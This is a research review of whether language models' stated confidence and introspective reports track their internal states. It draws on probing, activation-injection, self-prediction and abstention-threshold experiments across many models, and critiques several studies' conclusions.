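Models may use so few levels of confidence because their internal signal is coarse, or because the signal is finer and detail is lost when the model turns it into a number. A better way of asking could recover detail only in the second case.

The main evidence for a coarse confidence signal comes from asking a model the same question repeatedly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The model was right all ten times on 48% of the questions, wrong all ten times on 36%, and sometimes right on the other 15%. If these counts reflect the model's confidence, two confidence levels would be enough for most questions.

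However, these counts may hide finer differences. A model that answers a question correctly 97% of the time will still get ten out of ten in about three-quarters of such tests. The study also used a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes answers more uniform than they would be at 1. Ten wrong answers could be the same error ten times or ten different guesses, and a model's confidence could reasonably differ between the two.

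Token probabilities often bunch just below 100%, which might also suggest a coarse signal, but Sun and colleagues could spread them out by recalibrating.

More results favour the view that a model's report loses some of its internal information about confidence. In the same Gemma 3 4B study, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.62 to 0.84 for probes of its activations. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also treats such failures as a problem of readout, and acknowledges that a fuller prompt might bring out a usable signal. The loss is especially clear in the puzzles given to Qwen3-4B, where the model usually expressed uncertainty in words but usually did not express it as a score.

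Some information is lost at the last step, when the model picks a digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probabilities of the digits the model didn't print to recover useful differences between reports that gave the same number. Martorell and Bianchi found something similar for affect. The most likely digit had a correlation of 0.35 with the wellbeing probe, and averaging all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, raised this to 0.44. Rounding also adds to the loss. In two much larger models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, Dai and Wang found that the probability on round numbers correlated with how often the models reported them across different scales, at 0.93 and 0.91.

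A lossy report is therefore the better-supported explanation for small open models that must give a number without reasoning. How much detail the report loses is much less certain. A probe with an AUROC of 0.84 gives a better signal than the stated number, but a signal with only two levels could score that well. Miao and Ungar's correlation with graded accuracy is stronger evidence of fine detail. Even there, "lost" may be the wrong word, because the near-perpendicular directions suggest that the reporting process barely uses the accuracy signal.

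Most of this evidence comes from open models of modest size. The largest model in the intervention experiments had 27 billion parameters, and every model except Magistral Small stated its confidence without a chain of reasoning. A more direct test would take answers with the same stated confidence, preferably from a larger model, and check whether a probe can sort them into several groups with different accuracy. If the probe could find only two such groups, a scale with a hundred levels would be of little use to that model.

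## Whether models read their own state or judge the question

A model that states 95% confidence in a date for the Suez Canal and 60% in one for a minor Victorian canal might be reading its own state, such as whether it gives several dates similar probability. Or it might only have recognized that the second canal is obscure.

The experiments on Gemma's stored assessment don't settle whether the model reads its own state or judges the question. They show that stated confidence depends on the model's activations, but so does everything else a model writes, and the stored assessment could itself be a judgement of how hard the question looks.

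Researchers therefore compare the model with an outside observer. If a model has privileged access, it should report on itself better than a similar model can report on it from the same text. The observer has to be similar because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. A model that finds a phrase natural will tend both to write it and to call it natural, even if it never consults its own probabilities. (The Delegate Game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) instead examines which questions a model hands over, with controls for surface cues.)

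### Access to token probabilities

The most direct test comes from Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), whose *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* covers 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were very similar, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting values.

Their first experiment used 1,048 pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The researchers measured a model's preference directly, as the difference between the log probabilities it gave to the two sentences. They also asked the model about the sentences, for example which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. They then correlated each model's replies with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model, using the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed most. If a model has privileged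 access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

The models showed no such advantage. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Its replies did not match its own probabilities detectably better than those of nearly identical models or others in its family, and the correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was only 0.03 lower than with its own. After the researchers adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were, the correlation with unrelated models was 0.05 higher than the correlation with the model itself.

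The second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text. Its 4,000 items came from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The result was the same, including when the researchers looked only at the largest models.

The models answered the grammar questions well above chance, so they understood the questions and knew something about language, but they apparently didn't get their answers by consulting their own probabilities. However, the prompts asked which sentence was better, and a model that could read its probabilities had no particular reason to use them for that. The probability of a sentence is also different from the probability that an answer is right. The study is good evidence that these models don't consult their token probabilities by default, but weaker evidence that they can't.

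### Sampling temperature

In 2025, Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgement as a modest form of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. The paper proposes a stricter definition, in which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

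Researchers tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models could report their own sampling temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, each model judged the temperature behind sentences that it and the other three had written. No model judged its own temperature more accurately than another's, and accuracy was no better than chance in either case.

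Temperature changes the scores after the network has produced them, so the network has to infer the setting from the text. A model with access to its own token probabilities could do this from how often the sampler had picked an unlikely token, which is why the test bears on confidence. But one short sentence gives it few tokens to go on. Insiders and outsiders both failed, so the result doesn't show that an outsider can match a model that succeeds.

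### Predicting which answers are right

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a version of the test on confidence. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5 72B to make the same prediction about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These similar scores are not strong evidence against privileged access, because Llama answers about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that forecast success every time would have scored about the same. The two figures alone can't show whether either model had learned anything useful.

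When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted both its own successes and Llama's better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Knowing the subject seems to have helped a model judge an answer more than having written the answer did.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations hold information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack, whether or not the model can report it. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all the questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the three models they compared, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right and wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time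 on factual tests, so a probe could use one model's activations to predict another's correctness.

The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a probe using the model's own activations did about 5% better than the outside probe on factual questions, in all nine comparisons, but no better in mathematics. This selection puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because if it has learned to use the other model's knowledge as a cue, that cue is misleading on every question in the subset. But the same disadvantage applied in mathematics and produced no gap there, so the factual result is probably at least partly real. It fits the idea that models differ in which facts they have memorised.

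Small models may therefore have a little private information about which facts they know, but their stated confidence may not use it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behavior. Each model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did when trained on the same data about that behavior.

### When the reasoning is visible

A reasoning model can also estimate its uncertainty from the text it generates. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance, without reasoning and 0.851 with about 3,400 tokens of reasoning. On factual questions, longer reasoning made stated confidence more informative without making the answers more accurate.

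Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers DeepSeek had considered and estimated how likely each was to be DeepSeek's final answer. The spread of those estimates identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, almost matching DeepSeek's own confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and has to explore possible answers in writing first.

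That conclusion is too strong. On factual questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 even without reasoning, so some signal was available. The instructions also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and one printed example includes "My confidence is high". If an internal signal had shaped sentences like that, the outside reader could have picked it up from the text. The two measures also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ranked individual answers differently despite being about equally useful overall.

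Once a model has written out its reasoning, a second model can provide a confidence signal about as good as the first model's own.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Some of the best-known positive evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. The models predicted their own responses better than other models trained on the same facts did. Song, Mahowald and Hu object that the study didn't control for similarity between models, and note that the models needed training before they showed strong signs of introspection.

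Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, avoided that training. Their Introspect-Bench has 796 items in four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Word prediction | Name a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the response it would give |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning |
| Prompt reconstruction | Work out which of five similar questions produced a response |
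| Clue game | Write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word |

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's forecasts of what it would choose after reasoning were also closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were, so it wasn't just reporting its first reaction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly found that a model's own explanations helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger.

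These results are strong evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But Introspect-Bench compares each model with a varied group of others, none of them nearly identical to it, so the same objection about similarity applies. A model can also predict its next words by starting to work out what it would write. This gives it an advantage over outsiders but doesn't require it to assess how likely its answer is to be correct, which none of the four tasks tests.

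### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the model's state directly. He told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them. In some trials he then added an activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed anything. To succeed, a model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

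Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and usually fails. He also didn't directly show that the model represents its own state *as* its own state, which is one of his four criteria for introspective awareness.

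Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must require the model to use information that isn't in the input and to form a representation *about* its internal state, rather than merely react to that state.

One earlier kind of experiment fails the first condition. Researchers had derived labels from a model's activations and shown that the model could learn to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input, and these did as well as the model. They also scrambled the labels before deriving the direction in the activations, so that the direction no longer followed the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Confidence reports can mislead in the same way, because an internal probability can be predictable from the question.

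Lindsey's design meets the first condition, but Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. They added trials that used a prompt such as "You are obsessed with X" instead of changing the activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced the pattern found in Claude, often reported an injection in these trials too. The two models also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart when each had its own answer choice. The models may therefore notice only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models.

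For confidence, the first condition matters much more than the second. If a model's stated confidence tracked its internal probability more closely than any outsider's estimate could, the statement would be useful even if the model didn't represent that probability as its own.

Two later studies examined injections with tighter controls.

| | Ferrara | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight open models, up to 15 billion parameters | Three open models, 4 to 12 billion parameters |
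| Question | Did anything in your computation change? | Which of ten positions changed, if any? |
| Result | AUROC of 0.5007, where chance is 0.5 | 44% to 66% correct on average, where chance is 10% |

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that information about the injected changes was available inside the models. In the two models with carefully matched injection strengths, probes detected the change with 75% and 96% accuracy, and a model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. One untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. A graded report can evidently carry a signal that the answer lacks. However, the model was less confident after an intervention, which might be a general effect of disruption.

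In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the text identical across trials and scored only the first token of the reply, so the models couldn't learn anything from their own output. They traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, the units of the attention mechanism. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads help select the position it reports. Pointing the router heads at a different position usually changed the model's answer to that position.

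The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because Zou and colleagues selected the layer, the injection strength and the 300 concepts that worked best, while Ferrara pooled results over many interventions. Together they show that a model's report can depend on its internal state, even precisely enough to distinguish ten positions, but generally doesn't. An injection is also a large, artificial disturbance, and the difference between an internal probability of 70% and one of 80% is probably much harder to detect.

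### Estimates of general ability

Models also misjudge their overall abilities. In quick experiments for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Anthropic and OpenAI models about themselves without the system prompt that normally identifies them. The models could name their family, such as Claude, but not their version or size, and they tended to underestimate their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Letting the models search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. Variengien suggests that models may describe themselves based more on training text about older models than on their own performance.

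A model that estimates its general ability poorly can still give useful confidence estimates for single answers, because its stated confidence can be too low on every question and still be higher for the answers that are more likely to be correct.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, which implies that it was right on nearly all of those it claimed to know. GPT-5 therefore greatly understated its knowledge, but the answers it claimed to know were still more reliable than the rest. Telling models to answer as of a past date removed most of their claims to prior knowledge without changing their accuracy.

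### What an inferred report costs in precision

A model that infers its confidence from the question alone has to report the same figure for two questions that look equally hard. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about minor canals that all look equally hard. Its internal probabilities are calibrated, at 95% for half of the questions and 45% for the other half. An outside observer can do no better than report 70% for every question. That report is also perfectly calibrated, and giving it to more decimal places would add no information.

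With a threshold of 75%, where an error loses 3 points, a system using the inferred report abstains on all 200 questions and scores zero. A system using the internal probability answers the 100 questions it is more likely to get right. On average, it gets 95 right and 5 wrong, for a score of 95 − 15 = 80.

The inferred report raises the Brier score by the variance of the internal probability among questions that look the same. Here the internal probability is always 25 points from the average, so the penalty is 0.25² = 0.0625, which is 300 times the penalty for rounding an accurate figure to five-point bins. If models mostly infer their confidence, a finer scale would improve their precision very little.

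*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying a teenager's writing among similar answers. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across the models, so stated confidence depended more on which model had answered than on whether the answer was right. However, the study didn't measure internal probabilities, and the models may have had no useful signal to report.

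How much precision models lose by inferring their confidence depends on how much private information they have. Ashuach and colleagues found a 5% advantage, which suggests that this information is modest for factual questions, at least in small models. They used activations from the end of the question, so the 5% doesn't include any signal that arises while the model is answering.

### When an inferred report is good enough

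A confidence report inferred from the question works well if the cases differ in visible ways. A help desk's model might nearly always be right about opening hours and often wrong about tax. A confidence threshold can separate those two kinds of question without access to the model's state. An inferred report can also be enough for planning, such as estimating how many of next month's cases will need review, because errors on individual cases matter less when only the total is needed.

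If confidence can be inferred well enough from the question and answer, the model that gave the answer may not be the best one to infer it. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the past results of eight models, including Llama 3 70B. With a 5% error rate allowed, this predictor gave 30% more coverage than Llama's own token-based confidence. It transferred less well to new sets of questions, but recalibrating it on 5% of the new data made it about as accurate and well calibrated as a predictor trained on those questions. Like any inferred report, though, it can't distinguish between cases when nothing in the question or answer reveals the difference.

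## Whether models act on their confidence when they may abstain or delegate

A model's choices can reveal its confidence even if the confidence it states is inaccurate. If a model may skip questions and mostly skips those it would get wrong, it must be using some signal of its own reliability. Psychologists test animals this way because a rat can't report how sure it is but can decline a hard trial. The test also has a practical use for language models, because a system that lets the model decide when to abstain depends on the model applying the right threshold.

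### The threshold a model uses by default

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind ran such a test in four phases. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. In phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it using a separate set of 1,000 questions.

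In phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option, for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question did have one. The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts abstention in phase 2 from confidence in phase 1. Apart from an adjustment for the difficulty of the question, it is

P(abstain) = 1/(1 + e^((c − t)/τ))

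Here c is the model's confidence and t is its implicit threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. The policy temperature, τ, which is unrelated to the sampling temperature, sets how gradually the model shifts from mostly abstaining to mostly answering as its confidence rises. With τ near zero, the model would abstain whenever c is below t and answer whenever c is above it.

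| Model | Implicit threshold | Policy temperature | Abstained | Accuracy in phase 1 | Accuracy of the answers in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 20 points | 57% | 64% | 69% |
| DeepSeek | 74.2% | 18 points | 82% | 68% | 77% |
| Qwen | 67.5% | 22 points | 44% | 66% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.6% | 18 points | 27% | 55% | 57% |

The last column follows from the shares of right and wrong answers in the study, which prints slightly higher percentages for Qwen and Gemma.

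GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than the table suggests. The study also gives coefficients for a rule that uses confidence alone, which imply a threshold of 56% (2.746/4.871). The policy temperature is about 20 points under both rules.

Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic, or how closely passages from Wikipedia matched it. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other factor measured.

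Even so, GPT-4o did not choose very well which questions to skip. It got 637 questions right in phase 1. In phase 2, it skipped 566 and got 300 right. If it was equally accurate in both phases on the questions it answered in phase 2, it would have got about 60% of the skipped questions right, compared with 69% of those it answered.

### What the policy temperature means in practice

With a policy temperature of 20 points, a model abstains on 44% of questions when its confidence is 5 points above its threshold, and on 38% when it is 10 points above. At the same distances below the threshold, it abstains on 56% and 62%. Its confidence must rise by 88 points, most of the scale, for its abstention rate to fall from 90% to 10%.

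The table below applies the fitted curve to the earlier example of a 75% threshold, where an error loses 3 points and cases are evenly spread from 0% to 100%. The calculation assumes the model's confidence is perfectly accurate and its threshold is set correctly.

| Policy temperature | Abstains 5 points above the threshold | Abstains 10 points above | Average score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
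| 0 points | 0% | 0% | 0.125 |
| 5 points | 27% | 12% | 0.109 |
| 10 points | 38% | 27% | 0.070 |
| 20 points | 44% | 38% | −0.027 |

At 20 points, the model would do worse than one that abstained on every question and scored zero. It answers too many questions on which its confidence is far below 75%.

A soft threshold has the same effect as a sharp threshold applied to a noisy confidence. The standard deviation of that noise is about 1.8 times the policy temperature, so a temperature of 20 points is equivalent to 36 points of noise. The temperature would have to fall to about 1.4 points, or 2.5 points of noise, before the noise did only as much harm as rounding confidence to five-point levels does in the worst case. None of the four models has a temperature close to that low, so finer confidence levels would make almost no difference to when they abstain.

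However, the policy temperature measures sharpness only relative to the confidence measure the researchers used. If a model applies a sharp threshold to an internal state that its token probability tracks loosely, the fitted curve will still look soft. There are signs of this, since adding stated confidence improved the predictions for all four models, and Gemma's phase 1 activations helped to predict abstention even after the researchers had accounted for both measures (AUROC 0.77). The model's own rule may therefore be sharper than the 20-point estimate, but an operator who sees only token probabilities still has to plan for the full 20 points.

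### Steering a model towards or away from abstention

Phase 3 tested whether changing an internal signal changes abstention. The researchers selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, Gemma was much more confident in its best option than in abstaining, and on the other 25, the two confidence levels were nearly equal. The researchers used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for steering.

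On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how confident the model was in abstaining, so the direction probably also pushes the model towards or away from the fifth option, which is to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability shifting between abstaining and the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that maps confidence to a decision. But Gemma always picks its most likely option, so shifting probability to the fifth option is almost the same as deciding to abstain.

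Steering changed how often Gemma abstained much more than it improved Gemma's choice of which questions to answer. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered only a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them.

### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the prompt included the threshold, T%, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The model was told to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without writing the number down, and to answer only if the rating was above T%. Otherwise, it was to choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice.

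The fitted rule has the same form as before, but now it compares the instructed threshold with a break-even threshold, at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

break-even threshold = shift + scale × confidence

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a shift of 0, a scale of 1 and a policy temperature of 0. At 80% confidence, its break-even threshold would be 80%.

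| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | Break-even threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Qwen | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |

All four models responded to the threshold, but none switched sharply from abstaining to answering there. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4o's abstention rate should fall from 100% to zero as its confidence rises from 45% to 55%. Under the fitted rule, it falls from 90% to 83%. Raising the threshold by 10 points made GPT-4o's remaining answers only about 1.1 points more accurate.

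The policy temperatures here measure how sharply a model responds to a change in the instructed threshold. Dividing them by the scale shows how sharply it responds to a change in its own confidence. GPT-4o responds most sharply to its own confidence, at 17 points, followed by Qwen at 20, Gemma at 25 and DeepSeek at 37.

DeepSeek may answer questions of average difficulty far too readily, although the study describes it as essentially well calibrated. It looks closest to perfect, with a scale near 1 and a shift near 0, but the break-even figures appear to leave out the adjustment for difficulty, which is large for DeepSeek. Including that adjustment for a question of average difficulty would raise the model's break-even threshold from 76% to about 96%.

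Gemma's result depends on how its prompt was chosen. With the wording used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about 34% above that. Someone who tried only this prompt would have concluded that Gemma ignores thresholds. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold. Choosing the prompt this way favours a steep response, so Gemma's low policy temperature is partly a result of the selection.

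### Handing questions to a teammate

In the Delegate Game, from Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the number the team gets right. The model is told nothing about confidence or thresholds. Before playing, it sees a record of how the teammate did on similar questions. A separate test has already shown which questions the model can answer by itself.

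A model could play well by passing on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman controlled for each question's topic, length and share of characters that aren't letters, and for human difficulty ratings or answer type where the data included them. For models that reveal token probabilities, he also asked the model to estimate what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer, and controlled for that estimate. He then computed partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after removing whatever the controls can predict.

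Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions. The partial correlation between answering a question in the game and having answered it correctly in the earlier test was at most about 0.3. Ackerman also compared the models' decisions with the entropy of their answer probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several options. This partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, but few showed a clear effect on all four sets.

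Ackerman describes the ability as limited in resolution. The correlation with correctness is weak evidence of this limit, because it depends on both the quality of the model's confidence signal and how well the model uses it. The token probabilities had AUROCs between about 0.5 and 0.75. If a model got half the questions right, had an AUROC of 0.75 and split the questions perfectly by its confidence, the correlation would be about 0.37, so 0.3 is fairly good.

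The correlation with entropy is more informative, but it cannot reach 1 because the decision has only two possible values. If entropy followed a bell curve and a model delegated exactly the half of the questions with the highest entropy, the correlation would be 0.8. It would fall to 0.5 if the model acted on entropy plus random errors with a spread about 1.2 times that of entropy across questions. Such a model could distinguish its most certain answers from its least certain ones, but not answers with similar entropy. GPT-4o's soft threshold also suggests this.

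Some of the apparent noise may come from reluctance to delegate. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. Ackerman suggests that this reluctance may explain GPT-5's weak result. A reluctant model could have a precise sense of its own confidence and still show little of it in the game.

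### When wrong answers carry a penalty

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose relies on models becoming more cautious as the penalty for an error rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested whether they do. It gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K. The prompt stated the scoring rule, with a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points, and asked for a confidence level with each answer.

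A model should answer only when its confidence is above 91% if the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, and above 99% if the penalty is 100. On the two harder tests, a model following this rule would abstain on most questions once the penalty was high. The models instead kept answering almost everything, and their average stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

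The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence was above the best threshold. The scores below are averages over penalties of 10 or more, with the score at each penalty divided by 1 plus that penalty so that large penalties don't dominate.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, own decisions | Humanity's Last Exam, following stated confidence | GPQA, own decisions | GPQA, following stated confidence |
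|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

The mismatch was clearest in GPT-5-nano. On GPQA, its stated confidence averaged 68%, so with these penalties it should nearly always have abstained, but its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only 0.5% of questions.

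Following stated confidence improved every score in the table, but no model scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam, and the best score on GPQA was 0.007. Abstaining on every question would have scored zero, so nearly all the improvement came from answering fewer questions rather than from identifying which ones were safe to answer. The models were wrong to ignore the penalties, but acting on their stated confidence would have scored little or no better than always abstaining.

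### Why models follow thresholds but ignore penalties

The DeepMind models abstained more when the prompt set a higher threshold, while the models here barely reacted to a penalty a thousand times larger. The two experiments differ in several ways, and neither tested those differences separately.

A stated confidence threshold is easier for a model to use than a penalty for errors. A model told to answer only above 91% has to make one comparison, while a model told that errors lose 10 points must first calculate the 91%. The researchers never showed the model the threshold. But even a model that miscalculated it should still have been more cautious at a penalty of 100 than at 0.1, so difficulty with the calculation can't be the whole explanation.

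The experiments also differ in format. The DeepMind models replied with a single digit to choose from five numbered options, one of which was to abstain. In the penalty experiment, the models wrote an answer in their own words and stated a confidence. A model may be less likely to abstain once it has worked out an answer. But multiple choice alone doesn't produce abstention, since GPQA is a multiple-choice test and the models still answered nearly everything.

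The choice of models may also affect the results. The DeepMind team left Llama 3.1 70B out of its analysis because the model abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2, and Gemma needed a new prompt before it responded to thresholds. The results therefore describe models that abstain readily when given prompts that encourage them to.

Finally, the benefit of abstaining differed between experiments. Abstaining brought expert help in phase 4 and passed the question to a teammate in the Delegate Game, but it earned nothing in the penalty experiment. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining directly. They told GPT-5 mini how many points it would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and tested it on factual questions from PopQA, many about obscure subjects. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess, which showed whether it had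 withheld a right or a wrong answer.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Always abstain | 78% | 32% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect, although it should have made the model abstain on almost everything. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 made the model abstain much more often, but still not often enough. In the last row, the reward for abstaining is 40 times the reward for a right answer, and the model still gave two-thirds of the right answers it had.

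GPT-5 mini evidently wasn't calculating a threshold from the payoffs. More likely, cues in the prompt, such as a reward for abstaining or a warning to be careful, set how willing it is to abstain overall, while something like confidence influences which questions it skips. This would also fit the DeepMind results. A more direct test would be to give the same model the same questions twice, once with a threshold of 91% and once with a penalty of 10.

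### Prompts that make abstention more selective

Zong and colleagues looked for a prompt that makes models withhold mainly their wrong answers. Their prompt offers the model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for withholding, asks for its confidence, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They score the result as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Perfect selection scores 1, and skipping questions at random scores 0.

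They compared the prompt with an outside rule that ranks answers by stated confidence and keeps the same number of them.

| Model | Abstention chosen by the model | Outside rule using stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.380 | 0.328 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.490 | 0.275 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% across three models, but the individual results were an 8% loss, a 16% gain and a 78% gain. Most of the improvement comes from Llama 3 8B, the oldest and weakest of the three. For GPT-5 mini, an operator would do slightly better by collecting the stated confidences and applying the threshold outside the model.

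Asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence helped it choose which questions to answer. Without that request, it answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and its selection score fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Simply inviting models to say "I don't know" had even less consistent effects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. Prompts that encourage abstention therefore need testing on each model. Developers can also reward abstention during reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

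### Commitment and correctness

A model may also act consistently on its stated confidence even if that confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. To test this, Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence before being told that they could withdraw the answer. Each model was later shown its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

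He then used AUROC to measure how well stated confidence predicted each outcome. In the four models that answered without reasoning, confidence phrases predicted the decision to withdraw better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02. Reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16.

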